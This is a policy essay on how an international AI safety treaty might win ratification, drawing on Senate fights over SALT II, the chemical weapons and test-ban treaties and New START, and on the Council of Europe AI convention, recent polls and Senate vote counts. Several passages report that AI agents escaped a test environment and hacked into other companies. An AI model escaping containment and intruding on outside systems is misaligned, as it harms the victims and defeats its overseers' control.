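Russia lost little by revoking its ratification of the test ban, because the 44-state rule had kept the treaty from taking effect. The longer the gap between the first ratification and the last, the more time an early ratifier has to change its mind, and it can use a partner's reluctance as an excuse. If only the United States and China had to ratify an agreement, they could reduce this risk by exchanging ratifications on the same day.

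### The first AI treaty has one ratification

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024, requires governments to apply their existing commitments on human rights, democracy and the rule of law to AI. It doesn't limit training or ban superintelligence, so it should be much easier to approve than the MIRI drafts.

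*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews with people involved, reports that the United States and the European Commission dominated the negotiations. They disagreed most about private companies. The Commission wanted the convention to cover companies unless a government opted out. The Biden administration said it could accept binding rules only for public authorities and companies working on their behalf, because existing American law gave it little power over anyone else. Britain, Canada and Japan sided with the United States, and the Commission gave way. Governments must still address the risks from other companies, but each may do so by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking other measures.

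The two sides swapped positions on national security, and this time the Americans gave way. American officials wanted the convention to cover national security, partly to keep out governments such as China's that would refuse limits on their security services. The EU's members had just insisted on leaving it out of the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no authority to include it in the convention.

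The choice over how to treat private companies won American and British signatures on the first day, and Canadian and Japanese ones five months later, but none of the four has ratified. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under Trump. Biden's negotiators had matched the text to what his executive order on AI already required of federal agencies, and Trump revoked that order four months after the signing. Campaign groups also objected to the concession, saying that most of the risks to rights come from private companies, and companies lost interest in the talks once a draft showed that they had little to fear.

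The security exemption probably made it easier for the EU to ratify the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence without its members. The Commission claimed exclusive competence, meaning that the EU alone could join, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission submitted proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025). The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council approved it in April, and the EU ratified it on 15 May, the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

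The EU also had the relevant law in place. The Council's draft decision, reproduced by EU Monitor, would implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law, so members of the Parliament weren't voting for any new burden on companies. Ratification added little to existing domestic rules, as with the Kigali Amendment in the United States.

Only the EU had ratified the convention by 23 October 2026, when Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's treaty record, listed 21 signatories. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Its 27 countries are members, but none has signed, presumably because the EU claims the power to act for them.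 The three ratifications will therefore have to come from the other 19 members, 15 of which have signed. Ratifications by non-members such as the United States, Canada and Japan cannot replace them.

*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (Portfolio, 2026) reports on an analysis by Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". Signing a binding treaty improves a government's reputation, but ratifying it takes parliamentary time and may require new laws. Entry into force would also create a conference of the parties that could gradually narrow what each government may do at home. Governments may resist this while their competitors remain outside the convention.

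It is too early to call the convention a failure. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which had the same ratification rule, took more than two and a half years to enter into force and now has members around the world. Hoxtell expects the AI convention to get its five ratifications too. But the record so far is a reason not to count signatures as support, especially those of governments that won a concession in return for signing.

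### Drafting for more than one legislature

An AI safety agreement couldn't copy the convention in letting each government choose whether to cover private companies. That choice might please senators who dislike regulation, but companies carry out most large training runs, so a government that declined to cover them would accept almost no limit.

A security exemption would keep the agreement within the EU's own powers and avoid 27 national approvals, but in Washington it would lose some senators' votes as well as win others. The drafters could instead put the limits on private companies in a main text that the EU can join by itself, and the military limits in a protocol for the states concerned. The United States and China would have to ratify both together. Otherwise, one legislature might approve the main text while the other insisted on the protocol, and they would end up with different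 packages, as the Senate and the Duma did.

The conditions a legislature attaches to ratification need similar care. The Senate made Clinton equip troops against chemical attack, which he could do on his own. But the Duma's condition on START II depended on a vote in another country's legislature, where many members wanted the opposite. Before either side votes, the negotiators should show each other the conditions they expect and try to rewrite any that depend on the other country so that their own government can meet them alone.

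The Senate should probably vote first, because its conditions are the hardest to predict and China's Standing Committee can meet soon afterwards. Beijing would then know what the Senate had approved. If senators worried about committing the United States before China, the president could delay the American ratification until China was ready to exchange its own, as the two governments did with the Paris Agreement.

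## How do campaigns build support for a treaty, and what exists for AI?

If the Senate votes before Beijing does, most of the public campaigning over an AI agreement will happen in the United States. *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (1996) describes a similar imbalance in the 1970s, when Soviet leaders argued about arms control among themselves while American senators, officials, academics and interest groups argued in public and slowed the process.

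A ratification campaign only has to persuade the undecided senators, not the whole country. Campaigners look for endorsers those senators trust, answer technical objections, and organise constituents in the senators' states. They also keep an accurate count of expected votes so they can tell when the vote should be delayed.

### The head start against SALT II

The Committee on the Present Danger launched on 11 November 1976, nine days after Carter won the presidency and more than two and a half years before he signed SALT II. Its leaders included Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the first SALT agreements. Many members were Democrats, and one co-chairman was Lane Kirkland of the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, so Carter couldn't dismiss the committee as a Republican front. Together with groups such as the Coalition for Peace Through Strength, it warned that the Soviet Union was overtaking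 the United States. Platt describes a multi-million-dollar campaign against the treaty from 1977 to 1979.

The Carter administration started campaigning for the treaty late. Until the signing, it didn't let senior Pentagon officials speak publicly for the treaty, because it feared that talk of Soviet concessions would endanger the negotiations. It didn't put a political team in charge of ratification until June 1979. When several influential senators flew to Geneva for a briefing in the spring of 1978, the chief negotiator and his deputy were away. Their stand-in couldn't answer the policy questions, and a few of the senators came home more worried.

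Outside government, a group called Americans for SALT campaigned for SALT II, though many of the treaty's natural supporters found it disappointing. The Federation of American Scientists helped organise the group and printed its opening statement in *SALT Pros & Cons for Doves* in February 1979. The same publication described SALT II as a treaty that doves "privately consider largely a sham" and included the case for sending the negotiators back to try harder.

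The opponents' arguments were also simpler and easier to picture than the supporters'. In *The United States and SALT* (1979), a broadcast that presented both sides, opponents claimed that the Soviet Union had outspent the United States on strategic weapons by $104 billion in a decade. Supporters answered that the treaty reduced the danger of nuclear war and set equal ceilings for both countries.

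Platt thinks the committee and its allies influenced both elite and popular opinion, but Soviet conduct was pushing opinion the same way. The 40 Senate votes against Carter's chief negotiator came only four months after the committee's launch, so much of the opposition there probably existed already. The committee gave those opponents arguments and respectable allies.

### How the chemical treaty's supporters caught up

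Opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention had a similar advantage in 1996. Frank Gaffney, who ran the Center for Security Policy, faxed eight briefings criticising the treaty to Senate offices and journalists before the vote planned for September. Senator Jon Kyl visited other senators with an analyst from the Livermore weapons laboratory. Bob Dole's letter expressing reservations came with a list of prominent opponents, and the treaty's supporters had no comparable list. FAS's *Key Players and Profiles* names former defence secretaries Donald Rumsfeld, James Schlesinger and Caspar Weinberger among the opponents.

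*The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997) describes how supporters reorganised after the November election. More than 20 groups joined the Poison Gas Task Force, which Parachini chaired. Tax rules limit how much American charities may lobby, so the task force focused on public education. A second coalition shared information for lobbying, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association held its own strategy meetings.

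The task force commissioned a poll from two firms, one with Democratic clients and one with Republican clients, so that senators of either party would find it hard to dismiss. Of the 1,000 adults polled, 84 per cent supported the treaty and 13 per cent opposed it. The first release drew modest coverage. Then Senator Richard Lugar, a Republican, presented the same figures in the Senate press gallery in front of seven television cameras, and the Associated Press reported them.

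Another group sent more than 800 information packets to editorial writers and followed up by telephone. Newspapers published 171 editorials for the treaty and 17 against it. Campaigners then sent senators the editorials from their own states.

Business Executives for National Security, an organisation led by a retired air force general, recruited former military commanders, including some whom opponents had cited as critics of the treaty. Seventeen retired officers signed a letter to Clinton, which helped him because many senators did not trust him on defence. Some environmental groups had threatened to oppose the treaty because the government planned to burn its old chemical weapons, but an activist persuaded them to endorse it.

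More than 30,000 customers of one telephone company also sent messages to the Senate. But congressional offices pay more attention to individual letters from prominent local people, so one group, 20/20 Vision, looked for community leaders in the undecided senators' states.

### Did the campaign change votes?

Two days before the vote, supporters could rely on only 56 senators, and almost 20 Republicans had not said how they would vote. Seventy-four senators voted yes, including nearly all of those Republicans. They seem to have been responding more to Dole and Trent Lott, who endorsed the treaty in the last two days, than to months of editorials.

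The campaign may have influenced the vote indirectly. As late as early March 1997, some of Clinton's political advisers doubted that the treaty mattered to his agenda, and Krepon and colleagues credit the poll and the editorials with helping to change their minds. Jesse Helms reportedly dropped some of his conditions because of the poll. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee said a letter from legal scholars had dissuaded him from holding more hearings on the constitution. Parachini is the source for these claims and ran the task force, so he had an incentive to find that it worked. But he admits that the effect of letters and talk radio is hard to measure, and he concludes that politics decided the outcome more than the treaty's details did.

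There is also evidence that public support moved few Republicans. Senator Connie Mack of Florida received 13 favourable editorials from eight papers in his state and voted no. Parachini notes that ten of the 16 Republicans facing re-election in 1998 (63 per cent) voted against the treaty. Of the other 39 Republicans, 16 (41 per cent) did. The two groups are small and came from different states, but if the poll had worried senators, those about to face voters should have been more willing to vote yes.

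### Endorsers who came too late, and endorsers who came in time

Supporters of the nuclear test ban had a permanent organisation, the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, from March 1996, three and a half years before the Senate vote, but they still lost. Krepon and colleagues observed in 1997 that most arms control groups lacked working relationships with Republican senators, while opponents had excellent access to the party's right wing.

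The test ban also lacked an equivalent of the chemical industry. Parachini thought the closest equivalent was the nuclear weapons laboratories, which were due to receive billions of dollars to maintain warheads without testing, and he called their active support critical. But the laboratory directors expressed doubts when they testified. Clinton gathered generals and Nobel laureates a week before the vote. By then Kyl already had 42 firm opponents, and endorsements are much less useful once the senators they might have reassured have committed themselves.

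New START's supporters prepared earlier. The Council for a Livable World published its guide to Senate procedure on 25 March 2010, two weeks before the signing. In July, seven former commanders of America's strategic nuclear forces endorsed the treaty. Five Republican former secretaries of state published a joint article supporting it on 2 December, three weeks before the vote. Many senators were still bargaining then and could cite the article to defend a vote for the treaty.

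The endorsements can't take all the credit for the result, because some senators may have wanted Obama's modernisation money and cited the endorsements.

### A popular movement without a treaty

The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s had far more public support than any of these efforts. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 perhaps a million people demonstrated in New York, and in November voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states that voted on them. The House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149 in May 1983. The Senate set aside a similar proposal that October by 58 to 40.

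Even with a Senate majority, supporters could only have passed a resolution. The president controls negotiations, and Reagan opposed the freeze. In 1984 he won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Many voters evidently wanted a freeze but chose their president for other reasons.

The movement probably pushed Reagan to show more interest in arms talks, and may have made support for the 1987 INF Treaty easier to win. But that treaty eliminated only one class of missile and let the rest of the arms race continue, which was not what the marchers had asked for.

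Support for arms control in general also did not reliably mean support for a particular treaty. Platt cites a poll from late 1980 in which 83 per cent of Americans called it vital to reach an agreement with Moscow to limit nuclear arms. In another poll, soon after that year's election, 64 per cent agreed with Reagan that the United States should scrap SALT II and restart the talks.

### Who is campaigning for an AI agreement?

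The Senate has no AI treaty to consider, so nobody is running a ratification campaign yet. The groups that want an agreement have worked on earlier tasks. MIRI drafts treaties, the Future of Life Institute collects signatures, and PauseAI organises volunteers and protests.

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prohibit superintelligence, lobbies legislators. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, argued in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026 that the United States should ban superintelligence at home and build an international agreement based on "trust but verify". He points to a coalition of more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers calling for binding limits. These lawmakers could help with ratification in their own countries, but they have no vote in the US Senate.

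The largest show of support from inside the industry came on 28 July 2026, when employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies.

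The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By 2 August, Willison (2026) counted 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic and OpenAI had also endorsed the letter as companies, and he called it the most important open letter in years.

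*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a letter whose signatories asked for help building the tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. A senator could cite the letter to support verification research, but because it did not ask for a limit, it is not evidence that the signatories would accept a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Advocates of a ban, a pause and better tools could easily repeat the quarrel of 1979. Someone who wants to prohibit superintelligence might see an incident channel or a high compute threshold as a sham. If that person's organisation stayed neutral, the treaty might lose the votes of the senators who care most about the risk. The groups would benefit from agreeing in advance on the weakest text they would all campaign for.

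### Whom would undecided senators trust?

Some supporters of a prohibition on superintelligence already come from outside the usual safety groups. Miotti notes that Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has called for one. So have Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. But people judge a treaty by its terms, as Dole's change of mind in 1997 showed. Someone who wants a prohibition in principle might still reject an agreement that put Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

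Retired officers would be especially useful, because senators will ask whether limits on AI would leave American forces weaker. Recruiting them may be awkward for the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier", because hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had accused the Pentagon in an earlier letter of pressing companies to abandon limits on military AI (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). An organisation with military members and no part in that dispute would be a better recruiter. Business Executives for National Security played this role in 1997. Officers would also need to see how the treaty's text treated the armed forces before they could vouch for it.

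Religious leaders have also taken an interest in AI. CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026) mentions both an encyclical on AI by Pope Leo XIV and a statement from more than 200 economists, researchers and executives about AI's economic effects. The American Catholic bishops have experience of treaty campaigns, having backed New START in 2010. In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Samuel Rodriguez and Johnnie Moore wrote to Trump warning against autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody could control. Their opinion may influence Republican senators more than the pope's.

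Unions have large memberships in many states, but they care most about jobs, and a limit on AI training wouldn't necessarily protect any. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that he feared self-driving trucks would replace him. The published treaty drafts exempt self-driving vehicles, which might give a truckers' union a reason to stay out of the campaign.

### What do the polls measure?

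In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of Americans surveyed were concerned that future AI might threaten human survival, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The Egyptian news site El Balad reported further results from the poll, including on a question about pausing or slowing AI development.

AP-NORC asked adults about the speed of AI development (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). A Politico poll mentioned the risk of falling behind other countries (Goddard, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 2026). The firm Bryson Gillette asked voters about superintelligence in a survey reported just before the midterm elections (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026).

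| Poll and date of report, 2026 | Respondents | Question, in summary | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 16 September (Goddard) | Americans | Could AI destroy humanity? | 63% saw a real possibility |
| Politico, 16 September (Goddard) | Americans | Is it acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind? | Split |
| Quinnipiac, 30 September (El Balad) | Americans | What should happen to the development of powerful AI? | Pause 30%, slow down 47%, same pace 14%, speed up 5% |
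| Quinnipiac, 30 September (El Balad) | Americans | Does safety or staying ahead come first? | Safety 81% |
| AP-NORC, 8 October (Los Angeles Times) | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Bryson Gillette, 30 October (Mousicos) | US voters | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | Over half opposed |

A slowdown is more popular than a halt. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77 per cent wanted a pause or a slower pace, but fewer than half of them chose the pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it. A compute limit that left room for some growth would fit these answers better than a general ban on training.

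None of these figures measures support for a treaty. The Politico question about falling behind comes closest, but it describes a country that slows down while its rivals may not. An agreement with China is meant to remove that disadvantage. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81 per cent put safety first and 69 per cent thought it important to keep competing with China, so at least half of respondents held both views. This suggests that some people who want to compete would still accept limits.

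Campaigners could test public support for an AI treaty with one Democratic and one Republican pollster, as the Poison Gas Task Force did. A fair question would be whether people support an agreement in which the United States and China both limit the training of their most powerful AI systems and each can inspect the other's data centres. Half the sample should also hear the main argument against the agreement, because senators will hear it.

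Pollsters should also ask people whether a senator's vote on the agreement would change how they vote. In 1997 even self-described conservative Republicans said, by two to one, that they would prefer a Senate candidate who supported the chemical weapons ban, but most Republican senators facing re-election still voted against it. A survey respondent can oppose superintelligence without giving anything up, whereas a voter has to weigh the issue against taxes, prices and party loyalty. According to Mousicos's headline, the issue could affect votes, but the opposition she reports doesn't by itself show that it would.

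In the AP-NORC poll, few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI. That gives a senator little partisan reward for leading on the issue, but it may help a treaty that needs votes from both parties. However, about three quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. That gap would probably widen if one party made an agreement its own campaign issue.

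### Would company support help?

In 1997 opponents of the treaty said that foreign inspectors would steal trade secrets. The chemical companies that owned the secrets replied that the treaty protected that information. The companies had spent years helping to design and test the inspections. They would also lose export sales to automatic sanctions if the Senate rejected the treaty, so a senator could see why they wanted it.

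The motives of AI companies are harder to judge. After the July hacking incident, Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). He may well mean it, but a limit set just above the leading companies' newest models would also protect those companies from competitors.

Anthropic's position on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raises the same suspicion. Willison noted that the company did not join an industry letter supporting these models. Anthropic also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. It denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models. It said it was concerned about authoritarian governments and misuse for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but restricting distillation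 would also help its business.

In a Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so a chief executive's signature won't impress voters much. That distrust could help a treaty if people saw it as a restraint on the companies, but could hurt it if they thought the companies had written it.

AI companies and investors also spend money on elections, on more than one side. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These groups are fighting over domestic law, and it isn't certain how they would divide over a treaty. But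 a low compute limit would threaten investments far larger than their election budgets, so treaty supporters should expect better-funded opposition than SALT II faced.

Company support would be most useful on questions that companies are well placed to answer. Their engineers could tell senators what an inspection would expose and how much it would cost. This testimony would carry more weight if the company had first let inspectors try their methods in one of its data centres, since the chemical companies tested their treaty's inspections before recommending them. Support from a chipmaker, or from a developer trying to catch up, would be more persuasive than support from the market leader. Those companies have more to lose from a limit, so a senator could more safely infer that they think it is necessary or at least bearable.

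### The argument for staying ahead

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that the world will be safer if the United States keeps its lead in AI than if it signs binding limits. Keegan McBride is a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute, which favours free markets. They support talking to other countries about safety, but they think a treaty would restrain the United States while authoritarian governments ignored it and caught up, and that China could then shape AI to suit its own values.

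They also doubt that countries could agree on what to require. People in a single country disagree about what "safe" or "fair" AI means, and a global standard might pressure Americans to give up some freedom of speech. This is a good objection to a treaty that depends on shared values, but to limit training, Washington and Beijing would need to agree only on an amount of computing and how to check it. The free speech objection does apply to the MIRI drafts' restrictions on publishing AI research.

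McBride and Thierer argue that an AI treaty would be harder to verify than one on nuclear weapons, which need scarce and bulky materials. They add that powerful models are getting cheaper to train, and that governments would refuse inspectors the deep access to code and data they would need. Miotti replies in Persuasion that advanced AI still depends on a narrow supply chain and on data centres visible to satellites. He is too confident about satellites, which would probably miss a site big enough for a secret training run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

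Miotti, like McBride and Thierer, expects that within a few years superintelligence might take too little computing to monitor. He concludes that governments should act before then, while they conclude that monitoring will fail. Both could be right, in which case an agreement would provide some years of safety but not permanent safety. A senator would have to decide whether those years justified the agreement's drawbacks.

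McBride and Thierer's assessment of the danger has held up less well. In January 2025 they cited research suggesting that AI was unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats, and emphasised how it would strengthen cyber defence. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because of what it could do in cyberattacks. Three months later, the agents that broke into other companies' systems belonged to OpenAI, a leading American developer whose lead over China had not kept them under control.

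A defender of their position could answer that a treaty with China wouldn't have prevented that incident either, and that better American rules might have. That is a fair point, and a reason to pass domestic safety laws whatever happens to the talks. But companies and politicians resist strict domestic rules by pointing to Chinese competition. An agreement that bound both countries would weaken that argument, provided senators believed China was complying.

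The claim that rivals have no plans to restrain themselves is also less certain than it was. McBride and Thierer noted that China had declined to sign even a non-binding document on military AI. China has since joined a standing dialogue on AI risks, but it hasn't accepted a limit on training. An American offer of a conditional limit would test whether China would accept one. If it refused, senators who favour staying ahead would have better evidence for their view.

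## Where could the Senate votes come from, and when should a treaty be submitted?

If China accepted such an offer, the agreement would go to a Senate that Democrats have just won. They took nine Republican seats in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, their biggest midterm gain since 1958. When the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, they will hold 56 seats to the Republicans' 44, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). The 56 include two independents who vote with them, according to The Rio Times' *Who Will Chair Congress's Key Committees* (2026).

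Senators do not yet have an AI treaty to take a position on. The seats and statements below are on the record, but every estimate of how senators would vote is an inference.

### How many Republicans would it take?

If every senator votes and all 56 Democrats vote yes, a treaty needs 11 Republicans. A statute approving the same agreement needs only four, to reach the 60 votes needed to end debate. For each Democrat who votes no, supporters need another Republican.

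| Democrats opposed | Republicans needed for a treaty | Republicans needed to end debate on a statute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 4 |
| 4 | 15 | 8 |
| 8 | 19 | 12 |
| 12 | 23 | 16 |

An opponent's absence lowers the threshold for a treaty. But ending debate on a statute takes 60 votes however many senators turn up, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

Eleven Republicans would be a quarter of the party's senators. Democratic presidents have won a larger share of Republicans for some treaties, but a far smaller share for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.

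| Treaty and year of vote | Republicans needed | Republicans who voted yes | Share of all Republican senators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 22 | 29 | 53% |
| CTBT, 1999 | 22 | 4 | 7% |
| New START, 2010 | 9 | 13 | 31% |
| Kigali Amendment, 2022 | 17 | 21 | 42% |

New START is the closest match in numbers, and its 13 Republican votes came only after Obama promised more money for nuclear weapons. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska is the only one of those 13 senators left in the Senate after Susan Collins of Maine lost her seat in November.

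The nine-seat gain therefore overstates the gain in treaty votes. The National's *Who's in and who's out of US foreign policy circles* (2026) lists Collins and Thom Tillis, a prominent supporter of NATO, among the Republican foreign policy specialists who are leaving. If both would have voted for an AI treaty, replacing them with two Democrats who would also vote for it adds no votes, so the treaty gains only seven. Their departure also leaves fewer Republicans who could reassure doubtful colleagues.

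Eight of the nine seats are in states Trump won in 2024, so their new senators may not want to defend a deal with China. But all but one of the nine would not face voters again until 2032. The exception is Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who would face them in 2028 because he won the rest of another senator's term.

### What have senators said about an agreement with China?

On 23 September 2026, the day before Xi's summit with Trump in Washington, 17 Democratic senators wrote to Trump asking for a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use advanced AI. They wanted the talks to cover "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (IANS, 2026) reported that the letter also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause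 in development. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland led the letter. The 17 are at most 30 per cent of the new Democratic majority, and asking for talks doesn't commit them to vote for any resulting agreement.

Bernie Sanders, an independent, wants more. Ten days earlier, he had called for a comprehensive treaty with Xi that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. A treaty strong enough for him might lose the Republican votes it needs, and he hasn't had to say whether he would accept a weaker one.

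Supporters can't assume the other Democrats will vote for a treaty. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut told Semafor's *Debatable* that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and thought talks would probably lead to theft of intellectual property. Andy Kim of New Jersey told *Debatable* he was open to a dialogue but wanted details. The clearest support there for an agreement came from a Republican, James Lankford of Oklahoma, who wanted talks about limits so that there would be "some kind of international agreement". He didn't say whether he would accept inspections.

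Republicans who favour AI rules at home may not want an agreement with Beijing. In September, Josh Hawley of Missouri joined Blumenthal in pressing for a vote on a federal programme to assess AI systems (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley also proposed making companies liable for damage done by recklessly designed AI agents. But in January 2025 he had introduced a bill to stop American companies from doing AI research with Chinese ones, and in 2022 he cast the only vote against letting Finland and Sweden join NATO, so he seems unlikely to be one of the 11.

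One of Hawley's objections might help a treaty. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he opposes an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies work together on safety. If a treaty limited every company's training by law, the companies wouldn't need to agree on a limit among themselves.

Agreement between the parties on domestic rules is itself fragile. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar said in September that their talks on an AI safety bill were at a standstill (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On 9 November, however, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on permits that also deals with the cost of supplying electricity to data centres. That is more than the two thirds a treaty needs, but the bill requires nothing of China, and senators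 from both parties have constituents who worry about their electricity bills.

Evidence from the election is similarly mixed. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined AI with data centres, so some of those voters may have been thinking about electricity prices rather than superintelligence.

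| Senator | Agreement with China | Domestic rules or chips |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders (independent) | Wants a treaty with a pause and a ban | Wants the same at home |
| Van Hollen (Democrat) | Led the letter asking for one | Wants domestic safeguards without waiting for China |
| Elizabeth Warren (Democrat) | Signed the letter | Wants Congress to set chip controls |
| Kim (Democrat) | Open to talks | Wants limits on sales of chipmaking equipment |
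| Blumenthal (Democrat) | Wary of talks | Wants federal assessment of AI systems |
| Chuck Schumer (Democrat) | Not known | Wants to deny China advanced chips |
| Lankford (Republican) | Supports talks towards one | Not known |
| Hawley (Republican) | Not known | Wants federal assessment and company liability |
| Tom Cotton, Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch (Republicans) | Not known | Sponsor bills to tighten chip controls |

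### Could the senators who want chip controls support a treaty?

Warren supports both an agreement and chip controls, so the two positions are compatible. Chip controls also have more bipartisan support than anything else in this debate. Cotton's bill would require advanced chips to include location tracking, and a House committee approved a similar bill 42–0. Ricketts introduced a bill on chipmaking equipment with Schumer, Risch and Kim, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

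Chip location tracking would give treaty inspectors one of the tools they need. A senator who had voted for it would already have accepted that the government can monitor where chips go.

A permanent ban on chip sales would be harder to combine with a treaty. In November, a scandal over suspected Chinese spying on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led members of both parties to push for stricter rules in the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes one proposal that would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced American chips or using them remotely. If it became law, the United States could no longer offer China those chips in return for joining an agreement or keeping to it.

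Congress could let the ban lapse for a country that had joined an approved agreement and passed its inspections, but Cotton and Ricketts might consider that the worst part of the deal. The president could instead leave every chip control in place and offer China only a matching limit on American training. This would probably win more Senate votes, but China would have less reason to accept.

Even so, these Republicans may be the best source of the 11 votes. They have told the president what they want, as Nunn did with Carter, and he could give them much of it: tracking, money to catch smugglers, and a written promise that the treaty doesn't loosen controls. Some of them would still refuse any limit on American companies, and nobody can tell how many until the treaty is drafted.

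### Would Trump's endorsement bring in Republicans?

Trump has repeatedly rejected slowing AI down. On 13 September 2026 he said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and the next day he called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. He was reluctant to add new guardrails at the September summit because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). VOA reported that in Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and needed watching. These statements are consistent with the incident channel he has already accepted, but they give little reason to expect him to sign a limit on training.

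If he did sign one, he could probably win over Republicans whom a Democratic president couldn't. Many of them have opposed AI rules alongside him and would find it easier to change their minds if he changed his. Nixon and Reagan had a similar advantage with their arms treaties.

But Trump's advantage might be smaller than theirs. In Kreps and colleagues' theory, a hawkish president's signature reassures senators because he shares their fear of a bad deal. On chips, many senators suspect that Trump cares more about sales. Schumer accused him in September of being the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". The White House replied that it had the strictest controls in modern history. Then in November Trump pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Huang, who had resigned over the scandal. Trump might therefore need an endorsement from someone like Cotton, even though both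 are Republicans.

A Republican president could also lose Democratic votes. If 12 Democrats rejected his treaty, he would need 23 Republicans, just over half of the party's senators. He might well manage that, since Reagan lost only five votes in the whole Senate on the INF Treaty.

Congress can't bypass Trump by passing a statute. On election night he promised to veto Democratic bills, according to CityNews' *Democrats win U.S. Senate, ending Republican dominance* (2026). To override a veto with every member voting, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators, the same number as for a treaty, and up to 31 House Republicans, since Democrats hold at least 259 of the 290 votes required there. Even then, Trump could still refuse to make an agreement with China, so the lower vote threshold for a statute helps only if the president wants the agreement.

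### When should the president submit it?

Submitting a treaty early is less dangerous than fixing a date for the vote before the votes are there.

| Timing of the vote | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Soon after signature | Opponents have less time to organise | Supporters find out too late that they are short |
| After hearings and a head count | Senators can bargain over conditions | A crisis or an election intervenes |
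| In the session after an election | Retiring senators no longer have to think about voters | Little time is left to finish |
| After an AI incident | Congress pays attention | Anger at China, or a hastily written text |
| Under the next president | A president who wants limits may win in 2028 | Companies build stronger systems in the meantime, and the Senate changes |

A vote after hearings and a head count is usually the best choice, provided the leaders agree on a timetable before the signing. SALT II shows the risk of letting the hearings drag on.

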